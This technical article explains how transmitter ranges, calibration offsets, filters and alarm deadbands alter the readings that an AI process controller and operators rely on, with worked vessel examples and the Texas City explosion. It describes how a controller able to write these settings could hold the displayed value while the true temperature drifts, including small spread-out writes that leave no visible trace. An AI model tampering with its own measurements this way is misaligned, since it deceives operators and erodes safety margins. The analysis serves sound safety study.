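# How an AI controller can change its own measurements: transmitter ranges, calibration offsets, filters and alarm deadbands

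## How a reading reaches a controller, and which settings shape it

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps temperatures, pressures, flows and similar quantities near chosen values in systems such as refineries, chemical plants and boilers. A controller compares a measurement with a target and adjusts something in response, most often a valve. Both the controller and the people in the control room rely on a number that has passed through several devices and pieces of software, most of which have settings that change it.

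Measurement settings are writable values that change how a plant measures or reports its process, rather than how it drives the process. The main ones are a transmitter's range, the calibration offset, the filter, and an alarm's delays and deadband. Technicians and engineers normally maintain these settings, while a fairly simple program acts on the resulting readings. An AI controller (a learned policy or language-model agent that reads plant data and writes values affecting a physical process) might be able to do both. How much that matters depends on what each setting does, so it helps to follow one measurement from the sensor to the controller.

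For example, a controller might heat a vessel of liquid by adjusting a steam valve. The operators want the liquid at 180 °C, so the setpoint, the reading the controller has to hold, is 180 °C. The temperature transmitter covers 0 to 250 °C. If the reading reaches 190 °C, a high alarm sounds in the control room. At 200 °C, a trip shuts off the steam. A trip is an automatic shutdown by a safety system that should work independently of the ordinary controller, and this one has its own temperature sensor.

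### From the liquid to the screen

A reading starts at a sensing element, such as a thermocouple, which produces a small voltage that varies with temperature. *Lessons In Industrial Instrumentation* (Kuphaldt, 2009) defines a transmitter as the device that translates this raw signal into a standard one. The usual analog standard is a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, where 4 mA represents the bottom of the transmitter range and 20 mA the top. The bottom is 4 mA rather than zero so that a broken wire, which carries no current, isn't mistaken for a low temperature. On a range of 0 to 250 °C, the transmitter puts out 15.52 mA at 180 °C, which is 72% of the way up the range.

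McMillan notes in *Essentials of Modern Measurements and Final Elements in the Process Industry* that the current signal only implies its units and scale, so the receiving end needs its own copy of the range. An input card first turns the current into a whole number. Controlguru, a teaching site on process control, gives the example of a 12-bit card that counts from 0 to 4095. On that card, the vessel's 15.52 mA would become about 2,948. The control software then converts that count back into 180 °C, using a minimum and maximum entered during configuration. The range is therefore stored in both the transmitter and the control system, and the reading is right only while the two agree.

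The transmitter stores its settings in its own memory. Besides the range, these include a calibration correction, in the simplest case a constant that cancels a known sensor error (the calibration offset), and damping, a filter that smooths the signal. Changing them used to take a screwdriver, but a computer or handheld device can now write to the transmitter using HART, a protocol that adds digital messages to the same pair of wires that carries the current. McMillan reproduces a list of the commands a host can send, which includes setting the upper range, the lower range and the damping.

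The value then goes to the analog input block, software that scales it, can filter it a second time, and checks it against alarm limits. In a conventional plant, this block runs in the distributed control system, the network of computers that operates the plant's control loops. In instruments that use Fieldbus, an all-digital alternative to the 4–20 mA signal, it can run inside the transmitter. Emerson's *Rosemount 644 Temperature Transmitter with FOUNDATION Fieldbus Protocol* (2024), a manufacturer's manual, describes a compact unit that holds the damping, a two-point calibration, the scaling, the second filter, four alarm limits and the alarm hysteresis (another name for deadband), and also has a built-in control block. The whole chain from sensor to controller can therefore be in one writable device, and the location of a given setting differs from plant to plant.

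According to Emerson's *FOUNDATION Fieldbus Blocks Manual*, the input block converts the signal, zeroes very small values if the user has enabled that option, filters the result, determines a quality status, and then checks for alarms. Alarms therefore act on the processed value, so anything that changes the value earlier in the sequence also changes when the alarm sounds. The local display on the Rosemount unit shows the value from before the input block's filter, so a technician at the vessel and an operator in the control room can read different temperatures from the same sensor while a change passes through the filter.

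Emerson calls such settings "contained parameters". They are internal to the block and are not among its normal inputs and outputs, though other equipment may read and modify them remotely. Even a diagram of the control loop that includes every signal between blocks would therefore not show a write to the filter.

Alarm logic has its own settings. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford et al., 2019) describes a basic alarm as a trigger value plus an on-delay, an off-delay, a deadband or some combination of these. The on-delay is how long the reading must stay past the limit before the alarm sounds. The off-delay is how long the reading must stay normal before the alarm clears, and the deadband is how far it must move back past the limit before the alarm clears. The live values are stored wherever the alarm runs, in the transmitter or the control system. Plants that follow the industry's alarm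 standard also keep a master alarm database, which documents the results of a review of the plant's alarms, according to Emerson's *Alarm Management*. Engineers then use the database to configure the live system, as Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* describes. The vessel's intended alarm settings are therefore recorded separately from its current ones.

### What the controller does with the reading

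A feedback controller acts on the difference between the target and the measurement, then measures again and repeats. For the vessel, this difference is the error e, which is the setpoint minus the reading. The standard industrial controller is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Most loops leave the derivative part off and use only proportional and integral action.

With proportional action, the error determines how far the valve moves:

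m = K·e + b

Here m is the valve opening in percent, K is the gain, and b is the bias, the opening when the error is zero. The controller calculates the error as a percentage of the transmitter's span (the difference between the top and bottom of its range), not in degrees. McMillan considers this important and not well recognised. Suppose the gain is 2 and the bias is 50%. A reading of 175 °C is 5 °C below the setpoint, which is 2% of a 250 °C span, so the controller opens the valve by another 4 percentage points, to 54%.

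Proportional action alone can leave a lasting error. Suppose colder liquid starts to flow in, and the vessel now needs the valve at 54% to hold steady. The formula gives 54% only when there is an error of 2%, so the vessel settles at 175 °C. *Proportional-only Control*, a page from an online instrumentation textbook, calls this error proportional-only offset (it has nothing to do with a calibration offset). A higher gain shrinks it but can cause oscillation.

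Integral action removes it. The controller keeps a running total of the error over time and adds that to the output:

m = K·e + (1/τ)∫e dt + b

Now the error also determines how fast the valve moves. With the integral time τ at one minute, a constant error of 2% opens the valve by another 2% every minute until the error is gone. *Integral (Reset) Control*, from the same textbook, describes a steam-heated exchanger whose inlet suddenly cools. The steam valve keeps opening until the outlet temperature returns to setpoint, then stops. If the loop is stable and the valve has enough travel, the reading ends up at the setpoint whatever the load.

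But that guarantee covers the reading, not the true value, the temperature of the liquid. If the reading is 5 °C too low, integral action will bring the vessel to 185 °C just as reliably.

### Writes that drive and writes that measure

Some writes drive the process, such as a new setpoint or, when the controller is in manual mode, a new valve position. Emerson's blocks manual describes a mode in which a host computer supplies the setpoint. It also describes some protection for setpoints in general: upper and lower limits and, in automatic mode, a limit on how fast a change passes through to the output.

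Other writes, such as those to the filter time or the scale, change the measurement. The manual's parameter list for the analog input block includes no comparable limits on how far or how fast someone may change these settings, presumably because the block's designers expected people to change them rarely and carefully.

Raising the vessel's setpoint from 180 to 185 °C opens the valve and warms the liquid to 185 °C. The screen shows 185, so anyone watching can see what happened. Leaving the setpoint at 180 °C and writing a calibration offset of −5 °C also opens the valve and warms the liquid to 185 °C, but the screen returns to 180. The plant's record of the temperature is then wrong, and the high alarm sounds only at a true 195 °C. The trip still acts at 200 °C because it has its own sensor.

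Changing a measurement setting can also retune the loop. The PID calculation works in percent of span, so a new transmitter range can change how strongly the controller responds to each degree of error. An alarm deadband belongs with the measurement settings because it changes what the operators learn about the process and when, even though it doesn't heat the vessel or alter the temperature reading.

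For testing, the analog input block has a simulation function that replaces the measurement with a value someone types in. Emerson guards this function with a physical jumper on the instrument, which a technician has to reset after every power interruption. The Rosemount 644's calibration, scaling and filter settings have a software write lock instead, which is off by default according to the Emerson manual.

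### Why people change these settings

Most writes to measurement settings probably have ordinary causes, such as sensor aging. *LRV and URV Settings, Digital Trim (Digital Transmitters)* gives the example of a pressure sensor so fatigued that it reads a true 100 PSI as 96. The remedy is to apply a known pressure and correct the transmitter to match it. *Calibration Procedures* gives this kind of drift as the only reason to recalibrate a smart transmitter, and the drift is slow. According to McMillan, a smart differential pressure transmitter drifts about as much in ten years as an older analog one does in one year. Calibration writes should therefore be fairly rare, at least on good modern instruments.

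Ranges can change more often. *Calibration versus Re-ranging* defines ranging as setting the lower and upper values to get the desired sensitivity, which on a digital instrument doesn't require a new comparison with a known input. Operations staff may want a different range during start-up or shut-down, when the vessel is far from its usual temperature. Some range changes are mistakes. Control Global's *Closing the SMART instrumentation knowledge gap* describes untrained technicians who adjust the range to cancel out a calibration error, because this resembles the zero and span adjustment they learned on analog equipment.

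Filters reduce noise in the signal. *Transmitter Damping Adjustments* describes a pressure transmitter at the outlet of a large pump, where turbulence makes the signal flutter. Without a filter, the controller would respond to each flutter as though the pressure had really changed. Control Global's *Signal filtering* (2019) also gives high-frequency noise as the main reason for filtering.

The usual complaint about alarms is that there are too many. If the vessel hovers around 190 °C, its alarm may sound and clear repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), counts chattering alarms as nuisance alarms, along with those that require no operator action. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) treats the choice of deadbands and delay times as part of basic alarm design, and warns that nuisance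 alarms could impair operators' awareness. A wider deadband can therefore make a plant safer by reducing chattering.

An AI controller with maintenance duties would have good reasons to make any of these changes, and the write alone doesn't show why it was made. An offset of −5 °C corrects a sensor that reads 5 °C high but distorts the reading from an accurate one. Telling the two cases apart requires independent evidence of the true temperature.

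### The observation function

A little notation makes the problem easier to state. Let x be the true state of the process, y the readings that the controller and operators receive, and θ (theta) the list of measurement settings. Then

y = h(x; θ)

where h is the observation function, the rule that turns the true state into readings. For the vessel, x is the temperature of the liquid. The readings y are the number on the screen together with whether the alarm is sounding, and θ contains the range, the offset, the filter time constant, and the alarm's delays and deadband. (Strictly speaking, filters and delays give h a memory, so x has to include the recent history of the temperature as well as its present value.) The trip has a separate observation function with separate settings. Its independence is worth something only as long as a program that can write θ cannot write those too.

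Engineers normally choose θ so that y follows x closely enough for the job, then tune the controller and treat h as fixed. A controller that can only drive the process must change x to bring y to 180 °C. If it can also write θ, it can instead leave x where it is and change θ until y reads 180 °C. Either method satisfies an instruction to hold the reading at 180 °C.

If an AI controller that acts on y can also write θ, the consequences depend partly on whether its training or instructions would ever give it an incentive to change y through θ rather than through x. Much also depends on how far each setting can move y away from x, and for how long, which can be calculated.

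## Transmitter ranges and calibration offsets

The transmitter range and the calibration offset are the easiest measurement settings to work out by hand, because together they define a straight line. A transmitter converts the true value x into a percentage of its range:

percent = 100(x − lower)/(upper − lower)

It then puts out 4 mA plus 0.16 mA for each percent. Kuphaldt writes the result as y = mx + b, where m is the slope and b is the intercept, the value of y when x is zero. His example is a pressure transmitter with a range of 0 to 100 PSI, whose current in mA is 0.16x + 4. UC Santa Barbara's *Control System Instrumentation*, a set of lecture slides, does the same for a temperature transmitter that covers 50 to 150 °C. The slope is still 0.16 mA per unit because the span is also 100, but the intercept is −4, so that the line reaches 4 mA at 50 °C. The heated vessel's transmitter has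 a span of 250 °C, so its slope is smaller, at 0.064 mA per degree.

Kuphaldt calls a wrong intercept a zero shift, which adds the same error at every point. A wrong slope is a span shift, and its error varies along the range.

The control system then runs the line backwards, from percent to degrees, using its own copy of the range. Suppose the transmitter's range runs from L to U, the control system's copy runs from L′ to U′, and the sensor itself is accurate. With a calibration offset c, the reading is

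y = L′ + (U′ − L′)(x + c − L)/(U − L)

If the two copies agree, this simplifies to y = x + c, which does not depend on the range. Engineers can therefore re-range a working transmitter without making it less accurate. But the range still affects how strongly the controller responds and where the reading saturates.

### Span and loop gain

Suppose someone narrows the range of the vessel's temperature transmitter from 0–250 °C to 100–225 °C and updates the control system to match. At 180 °C the screen still shows 180. But a 5 °C shortfall is now 4% of the span instead of 2%, so a controller with a gain of 2 opens the valve by 8 percentage points instead of 4. Halving the span has doubled the loop gain (the combined gain of the controller, valve, process and transmitter), even though the controller's tuning is unchanged.

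Inst Tools' *Steady-State Process Gain* (2018) reprints an example of this from Kuphaldt's textbook. A flow transmitter covers 0 to 200 litres a minute. With the controller in manual, a 10% change in its output changes the flow by 15 litres a minute, which is 7.5% of the span, so the apparent process gain is 0.75. A technician then re-ranges the transmitter to 0–150. The same step still changes the flow by 15 litres a minute, but this is now 10% of the span, so the apparent gain is 1, although the pipe and valve have not changed. A loop that used to be steady may now oscillate, and the remedy is to cut the controller's gain to three quarters of its old value.

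The amount of retuning needed depends on the form of the PID equation. In some forms the gain multiplies every term, so changing the gain is enough. In the form used for the vessel in the previous section, the proportional and integral terms have separate constants. If the span were halved, K would have to go from 2 to 1 and the integral time from one minute to two.

A higher loop gain can help some loops. According to Control Global's *Effect of Measurement Span on Loop Performance* (2016), many level and composition loops run with much less gain than they could use, and a narrower span makes them better at rejecting disturbances. Where the gain was already near its limit, the engineer should halve the controller gain when halving the span. The article also warns that in temperature, pH and composition loops, the extra oscillation may appear only at low production rates, when the process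 responds more strongly. A range change could therefore pass every check when it is made and cause oscillation weeks later.

An instrument's turndown limits how much its span can be changed. Kuphaldt defines turndown as the ratio of the largest span that an instrument allows to the smallest. His example is a pressure transmitter with a maximum span of 300 PSI and a turndown of 20:1, which a technician could set to a span as narrow as 15 PSI. Changing this transmitter's range could by itself change the loop gain by a factor of up to 20. An AI controller that can write the range but not the tuning constants can therefore still retune the loop by raising or lowering its gain.

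Fieldbus and wireless transmitters can avoid this by sending the value in engineering units rather than as a percentage. A footnote to the flow example on Technocrazed explains that such a transmitter reports a change of 10 litres a minute as 10 litres a minute whatever its range, so the apparent process gain at the controller stays the same. The controller may still convert the value to a percentage internally, using its own scale. In that case, changing the scale in the control block would have the same effect as changing the range of a transmitter that sends percentages.

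### When the two copies of the range disagree

Suppose someone re-ranges the vessel's transmitter to 0–300 °C but the control system still assumes 0–250 °C. At a true 180 °C, the transmitter puts out 60% of its signal, which the control system converts to 150 °C. The controller responds to the apparent 30 °C shortfall by adding steam. It would keep heating the vessel until the reading reached 180 °C, or 72% of the signal, when the true temperature would be 216 °C.

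The vessel shouldn't get that far, because the independent trip shuts off the steam at 200 °C. At that moment the control room screen would show about 167 °C. The high alarm, set at a reading of 190 °C, would not sound until the true temperature reached 228 °C.

Someone would probably notice a sudden 30 °C drop on the screen, but smaller mismatches are easier to miss. With the transmitter at 0–255 °C, the reading drops by only about 3.5 °C at first, and the vessel then settles at 183.6 °C while the screen shows 180 °C again.

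A mismatch can also imitate an offset exactly. If the transmitter's range becomes 5 to 255 °C and the control system keeps 0 to 250, the spans are equal, so the slope is right but every reading is 5 °C low. Locking the calibration settings therefore does little good if the range is still writable. *How to calibrate a Smart transmitter?*, a post on an automation forum, points out that staff can set the range from the control room, so it may even be easier to change than the calibration.

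A range mismatch leaves one trace on transmitters that also communicate digitally, which is that the digital reading differs from the one derived from the current. Kuphaldt shows this with the worn sensor from the previous section, which reads a true 100 PSI as 96. If a technician compensates by setting the top of the range to 96, the current is correct at 20 mA, but a digital query still returns 96 PSI. For the vessel whose transmitter was re-ranged to 0–300 °C, a digital query would return the correct temperature, which would differ from the one on the screen.

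Smart transmitters have separate corrections for the incoming sensor signal and the outgoing current. If an offset is added to the output correction, the digital value and the current no longer match, but an offset in the input correction changes both together, so they still match.

### Values beyond the range

The straight line applies only within the transmitter's range. Above the upper range value the signal stops rising, apart from a small margin that most transmitters allow, and below the lower range value it stops falling. The reading then stays at the limit however far the process moves beyond it.

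According to a Control Global article, engineers have commonly narrowed the span of temperature transmitters to improve accuracy, since much of the measurement error is a percentage of span. This reason is weaker with smart transmitters, but the article still describes the practice as worthwhile. It also describes a second transmitter as useful for covering the lower start-up temperatures that a narrow range would miss.

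Suppose someone sets both copies of the vessel's range to 0–185 °C. At the normal 180 °C everything looks fine, and the loop responds slightly faster. But the 190 °C alarm can no longer sound, because no reading can reach 190 °C. Unless the software checks alarm limits against the new range, the configuration will still show the alarm as enabled, with the correct limit. At a true 198 °C, the controller receives a reading of 185 °C, which is still above setpoint, so it keeps closing the valve, but no harder than it would at a true 185 °C.

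The problem is much worse if the range ends below the setpoint. With a range of 0–175 °C and a setpoint of 180 °C, the reading is always at least 5 °C below the setpoint. Integral action then opens the steam valve fully and holds it open, and only the trip ends the heating. A control system may reject a setpoint outside the range, but it would have to repeat that check whenever the range changes.

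### What integral action does to an offset

With matched ranges, an offset c makes the reading x + c, where x is the true temperature, so integral action brings the true temperature to the setpoint minus c. The −5 °C offset in the previous section therefore left the vessel at 185 °C while the screen showed 180 °C.

A proportional-only controller would hide the error less well. Suppose its gain is 2 and each percentage point of valve opening changes the vessel's final temperature by 1% of span, or 2.5 °C. With the offset of −5 °C, the vessel settles about 3.3 °C too hot and the screen shows about 178.3 °C. The gap between the reading and the setpoint is a third of the offset. Integral action closes this gap, which removes the visible evidence of the offset.

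The remaining evidence is indirect. Right after the write, the reading dips to 175 °C and then recovers, much as it would if colder liquid had arrived. Fifty writes of 0.1 °C each, spread over a day, would probably leave no recognisable dip. The vessel also needs slightly more steam. If the liquid enters at 20 °C and little heat escapes, heating it to 185 °C rather than 180 °C takes about 3% more, which a slightly higher liquid flow would also explain. The reading itself doesn't reveal the offset, because there is no second sensor to compare it with.

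The table compares the offset with a setpoint write that has the same effect on the liquid, and with the 0–300 °C mismatch. All temperatures are in °C. They are true values, except for those shown on the screen.

| Write | Vessel settles at | Screen shows | Alarm sounds at | Trip with its own sensor acts at | Trip sharing the transmitter acts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 180 | 190 | 200 | 200 |
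| Setpoint raised to 185 | 185 | 185 | 190 | 200 | 200 |
| Offset of −5 | 185 | 180 | 195 | 200 | 205 |
| Transmitter at 0–300, control system at 0–250 | 216, unless tripped first | 180 | 228 | 200 | 240 |

The setpoint write visibly reduces the safety margin. The vessel now runs 5 °C below its alarm instead of 10 °C, so the alarm will alert operators to an upset sooner. With the offset, the actual temperature at which the alarm sounds rises along with the vessel temperature, so the gap between them stays at 10 °C. However, the margin before the trip falls from 20 °C to 15 °C, and the screen doesn't show this change.

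If the trip shares the transmitter, the vessel temperature, the alarm point and the trip point all rise by 5 °C, and the margins between them stay the same. Only the physical limits, such as the temperature at which the liquid decomposes or the vessel weakens, are unchanged. Giving the trip an independent sensor prevents its trip point from shifting with the others.

An offset in the other direction is usually less dangerous for a heated vessel. If readings are 5 °C too high, the liquid settles at 175 °C and the alarm sounds early, at a true 185 °C. This may spoil the product, but it keeps the vessel further from its limits. In a cooling process, readings that are too high would be the dangerous ones.

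### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. A badly calibrated transmitter with a short range was part of the cause, though no AI was involved and nobody had tampered with an instrument. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) documents the transmitter's behaviour in unusual detail.

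Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. Its level transmitter covered a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet. The transmitter triggered one high-level alarm at 72%, or 7.6 feet. An independently wired switch should have triggered a second alarm at 7.9 feet. For more than three hours, the operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower while none flowed out.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
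|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning, end of first filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down to the relief valves. The valves opened and sent it to a drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 1:20 p.m. An idling diesel truck most likely ignited the cloud.

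Clipping kept the reading from rising above 100%, and the reading fell because the liquid was getting hotter. The transmitter measured level by weighing a metal body hanging in the liquid. Buoyancy makes the body seem lighter as more of it is submerged. Once the liquid covers the body completely, a further rise in level makes no difference, and the reading depends only on the liquid's density. Hydrocarbons become less dense as they heat up, so for most of the morning the reading was in effect a rough measure of temperature.

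The right calibration would have allowed for the density of the liquid in the tower. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found the transmitter set for a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.8, and calculated from shop tests that it would read 100% when submerged in liquid with a specific gravity of 0.705. At 300 °F, the temperature at the base of the tower when it overflowed, the liquid's specific gravity was about 0.55. Dividing 0.55 by 0.705 gives 78%, which matches the reading on the screen. The error was therefore in the slope rather than a constant offset. The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process, and the technicians who calibrated the transmitter said they couldn't get the data sheets.

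The board operator believed the reading. He expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, and it appeared to be dropping. He also thought the tower was safe as long as the level stayed within the transmitter's span, which is reasonable only if the reading is reliable near the top of that span.

The other warnings also failed. The transmitter's own alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for the rest of the incident, but operators were used to that. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's public meeting slides, *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007), report that operators had filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range in most of the unit's 19 startups since 2000. The separate switch never sounded, most likely because worn and misaligned parts were binding. The glass gauge on the tower had been too dirty to read for years. A flow meter wrongly showed liquid leaving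 the tower, and the control system displayed the inflow and outflow on different screens. Nothing shut off the feed automatically when the level was high.

Many of the causes had little to do with instruments. Staff had reported the faulty transmitter before the startup, but supervisors decided there was no time to repair it. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, and the one experienced supervisor on his shift left for a family emergency and was not replaced. The stack had no flare to burn off what it released, and everyone who died was working in or near trailers that BP had placed close by. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed safety deficiencies at every level of the company, after years of budget cuts. In *Texas City Refinery explosion*, Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020) likewise put senior leaders' lack of commitment to safety at the root of the accident.

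If the transmitter had been calibrated with the correct density, the reading would have stayed at about 100% instead of falling to 78%. It still couldn't have shown 158 feet, but the operator wouldn't have seen the falling trend that reassured him.

The error alone didn't fill the tower. The startup procedure called for the outlet valve to be in automatic with a setpoint of 50%, but the operator had closed it by hand. Every false reading in the table is above 50%, so a working automatic loop would probably have opened the valve and drained liquid all morning. But operators generally preferred to run the level much higher than the procedure required. With a setpoint of 90%, the loop would have started closing the valve before noon, with nearly 100 feet of liquid in the tower.

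## Signal filters and damping

A filter causes errors only when the temperature changes, whereas a wrong range or offset can keep a reading away from the true value for as long as the setting stands. If the vessel stays at 185 °C, the filtered reading eventually reaches 185 °C, however long the time constant is. An ordinary calibration check would therefore miss the filter's errors, because a technician applies a steady, known temperature and waits for the reading to settle.

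### The filter equations

The usual filter in transmitters and input blocks is first-order. If x is the true temperature, y is the reading, and the sensor is accurate, then

τ dy/dt + y = x

where τ is the filter time constant. The reading moves towards the true value at a speed proportional to the gap between them. After a sudden change it covers 63% of the gap in one time constant and 95% in three.

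Software works on samples, so it uses

y_k = αx_k + (1 − α)y_(k−1)

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest sample. For samples Δt apart, setting α = Δt/(τ + Δt) makes the filter behave roughly like the continuous one. If the input block samples the vessel every 20 seconds and τ is 3 minutes, α is 0.1, and the influence of each older sample fades by 10% at each step, never quite reaching zero.

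A moving average instead gives equal weight to the last m samples and none to older ones. In *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, Adnan (2013) calls these two filters the most common in industry.

If the transmitter's damping and the input block's filter are both on, their delays add up when the signal rises or falls at a steady rate, so someone who checks only one setting can miss most of the lag.

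### Slow ramps and short peaks

Suppose the steam valve sticks and the vessel warms at 2 °C a minute. With τ at 3 minutes, the reading soon lags the true temperature by 6 °C (τ times the rate). When the vessel reaches 190 °C, the screen shows 184 °C, and the high alarm sounds about 3 minutes late, when the vessel is at 196 °C. The trip still acts at 200 °C, so operators have about 2 minutes between the alarm and the trip instead of 5.

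An offset of −6 °C would delay the alarm just as much on this ramp, but it would also make the reading 6 °C low when the temperature was steady. The filter's error depends on how fast the temperature changes. If the vessel warmed at 0.2 °C a minute, the filtered reading would be only 0.6 °C low.

Short excursions can vanish from the alarm system altogether. If the temperature jumps from 185 to 195 °C for one minute and then drops back, the reading peaks at

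185 + 10(1 − e^(−1/3)) ≈ 187.8 °C

and the 190 °C alarm never sounds. The excursion would have to last about 2.1 minutes to set it off. Even a one-minute jump to 200 °C would produce a peak of only 189.3 °C, so the trip would shut off the steam with no alarm beforehand.

The temperature of a vessel full of liquid rarely changes that fast, but pressures and flows do. McMillan (2015), in *Tuning and Control Loop Performance*, gives the example of compressor surge, a violent oscillation in flow that damages seals and the rotor. It repeats every one to two seconds, and a damping setting of 1.7 seconds is enough to hide it. One engineer told McMillan that he had to reduce the damping on a supplier's transmitters from the default 1.2 seconds to 0.2 to keep a compressor from tripping. Whenever someone replaced a transmitter at night or on a weekend, the new one had the default damping, and a compressor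 shut down.

### Noise and hidden variation

How much noise a filter removes depends on α. If the noise is white, meaning that the error in each sample is independent of the others, the variance of the filtered reading is the original variance times the sum of the squared weights:

α²[1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …] = α/(2 − α)

With α at 0.1, the filter leaves 1/19 of the noise variance, or about 23% of the standard deviation. *InsertAnything* (2026), a paper on robots that fit parts together, derives the same formula for a filter on the robot's force signal and gives the average age of the data as (1 − α)/α samples. For the vessel that is nine samples, or 3 minutes. A moving average of 19 samples has the same noise reduction and the same average age.

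If the scatter came from the sensor, the filtered reading is closer to the true temperature. If the liquid's temperature was really fluctuating, the product still goes through every fluctuation, but the screen shows less than a quarter of each one.

The same happens with regular oscillations. A filter multiplies the amplitude of an oscillation with angular frequency ω by 1/√(1 + (ωτ)²). Suppose the vessel temperature swings 12 °C either side of 180 °C every 6 minutes. The true temperature peaks at 192 °C, above the alarm limit, but with τ at 3 minutes the displayed temperature peaks at 183.6 °C.

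Smoother trends have misled experienced people. McMillan describes an engineer whose company nearly stopped him from presenting a conference paper because it considered his discovery a trade secret. He had made the filter the slowest element in the loop and was plotting only the filtered signal. At another plant, staff found that a temperature sensor set in a block of metal gave a steadier trend than one in the molten polymer, so they moved the other sensors into metal. They realised something was wrong when customers complained about the product. People can also mistake an improvement for a problem. After a phosphorus furnace got a much faster pressure transmitter, it tripped less often, but the charts looked rougher and operations staff worried. Readings from the old transmitter, kept for comparison, showed that the true variation had gone down.

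### Phase lag and oscillation

A filter also delays an oscillation by a phase angle of arctan(ωτ). For the 6-minute swing above, this is 72°, or a fifth of a cycle, so each peak appears on the screen about 1.2 minutes late. The angle approaches 90° for very fast oscillations.

Feedback pushes against the error. If the delays around the loop add up to half a cycle, the push arrives when the temperature is already swinging back and makes the swing bigger. The loop then oscillates indefinitely if its gain at that frequency is 1, and with growing swings if the gain is higher.

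The vessel's controller has a gain of 2, and its integral action opens the valve another 1% every minute while the error stays at 1%. (In the common form of the PID equation, where the gain also multiplies the integral term, this is an integral time of two minutes.) Suppose the vessel does not respond to the valve for one minute (the dead time), and then responds with a time constant of 10 minutes. As before, one percentage point of valve opening eventually changes the temperature by 1% of span. Without a filter, this loop swings a few times after a disturbance and settles. A 2-minute filter brings it to the edge of instability, where it oscillates with a period of about 20 minutes. With a 3-minute filter, the oscillation grows until the valve hits its limits or the trip acts.

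In the 2-minute case, the operators would see a clean, slow wave about 15% smaller than the real one. Because it wouldn't look like a measurement problem, they would naturally suspect the controller's tuning or a sticking valve, although neither has changed.

Heavier filtering doesn't always cause visible oscillation. McMillan notes that when the filter becomes the largest time constant in the loop, engineers can sometimes raise the controller gain, and the displayed errors then shrink further. Engineers have to calculate the true errors from the filter equation.

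### How engineers choose the time constant

Filtering keeps noise from moving the valve and can also allow a higher controller gain. McMillan gives the example of older control systems that record temperature in coarse steps, which a filter of around 30 seconds can smooth enough to allow the higher gain. Most temperature processes change slowly enough that the added lag is acceptable, although it worsens the response to fast disturbances.

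McMillan's rule for a well-tuned loop is that the measurement lags should total less than a fifth of the process dead time. The vessel has a dead time of one minute, so its limit is 12 seconds. He adds that most real controllers run at less than half the gain they could use, and that lags up to the full dead time have little effect on these loops if the process itself is much slower. 3 minutes is far too long by either standard.

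His later book makes the dependence on tuning explicit. For a process that settles by itself, like the vessel, the extra measurement delay that needs no retuning is

0.5(λ + θ) − θ

where θ is the existing dead time and λ is the time constant with which the engineer wants the loop to respond. If θ is one minute and λ is three, the loop can take another minute of delay. For a process that keeps drifting until something stops it, such as the level in a tank, the factor is 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the same numbers leave no room at all. A filter write that is harmless on one loop could therefore destabilise the loop next to it.

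### Filter length and alarm delay

Filtering a measurement reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Adnan simulated a measurement, sampled once a second, whose mean jumped from 0 to 3 and whose variance jumped from 1 to 4 when a fault occurred. With an alarm limit of 1.7 and no filter, 39 samples from normal operation were over the limit and 263 samples taken after the fault were under it. A moving average of eight samples reduced these counts to 0 and 31, but the alarm came 6 seconds after the fault instead of almost at once.

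Much of that delay came from leaving the limit at 1.7. When Adnan adjusted the limit for each filter length so that false and missed alarms were equally common, the average delay with the eight-sample filter was 3.1 seconds.

| Samples averaged | False and missed alarms (each) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 1.33 s |
| 3 | 4.2% | 1.65 s |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.95 s |
| 6 | 0.9% | 2.6 s |
| 8 | 0.3% | 3.1 s |

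Each extra sample adds about 0.3 seconds of delay and improves accuracy by less than the one before. In Adnan's design method, the engineer finds the shortest filter that meets the accuracy target and the longest that meets the delay target, then picks a length in that range. If the targets are at most 5% errors and 2 seconds of delay, three or four samples will do. If the shortest filter that is accurate enough is too slow, no length meets both targets and someone has to relax at least one of them.

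These figures apply to a sudden, large fault in normally distributed data. On a slow ramp like the vessel's, a moving average of m samples lags the signal by (m − 1)/2 samples, however serious the fault is.

### Learned controllers and a changed filter

Engineers can calculate how a new filter will affect a PID loop. The effect on a learned policy is harder to predict, because the policy was trained on readings that passed through one particular filter.

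A policy might estimate how fast the vessel is warming from the difference between successive readings. Half a minute after the temperature starts to rise at 2 °C a minute, a reading with a half-minute filter is climbing at about 1.3 °C a minute, and one with a 3-minute filter at only 0.3. A policy trained on the shorter filter and then given the longer one would therefore underestimate the warming by a factor of four when early action matters most. It would overreact if the filters were switched the other way.

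In principle a policy could undo the filter. Without noise, two successive readings are enough to recover the raw value:

x_k = [y_k − (1 − α)y_(k−1)]/α

But this correction requires the right α. On the 2 °C-a-minute ramp, a policy that had learned to correct for a half-minute filter would add back 1 °C to a reading that is now 6 °C low.

Most of the experimental evidence is about pure delay, where the policy receives an accurate but old observation. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) explains that delay breaks the Markov assumption behind most reinforcement learning, which is that the current state contains everything needed to predict what happens next. The survey's remedies include giving the policy past observations and actions, giving it a memory, and varying the delay during training. Engineers who expect a plant's filters to change could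 also vary the filter time during training.

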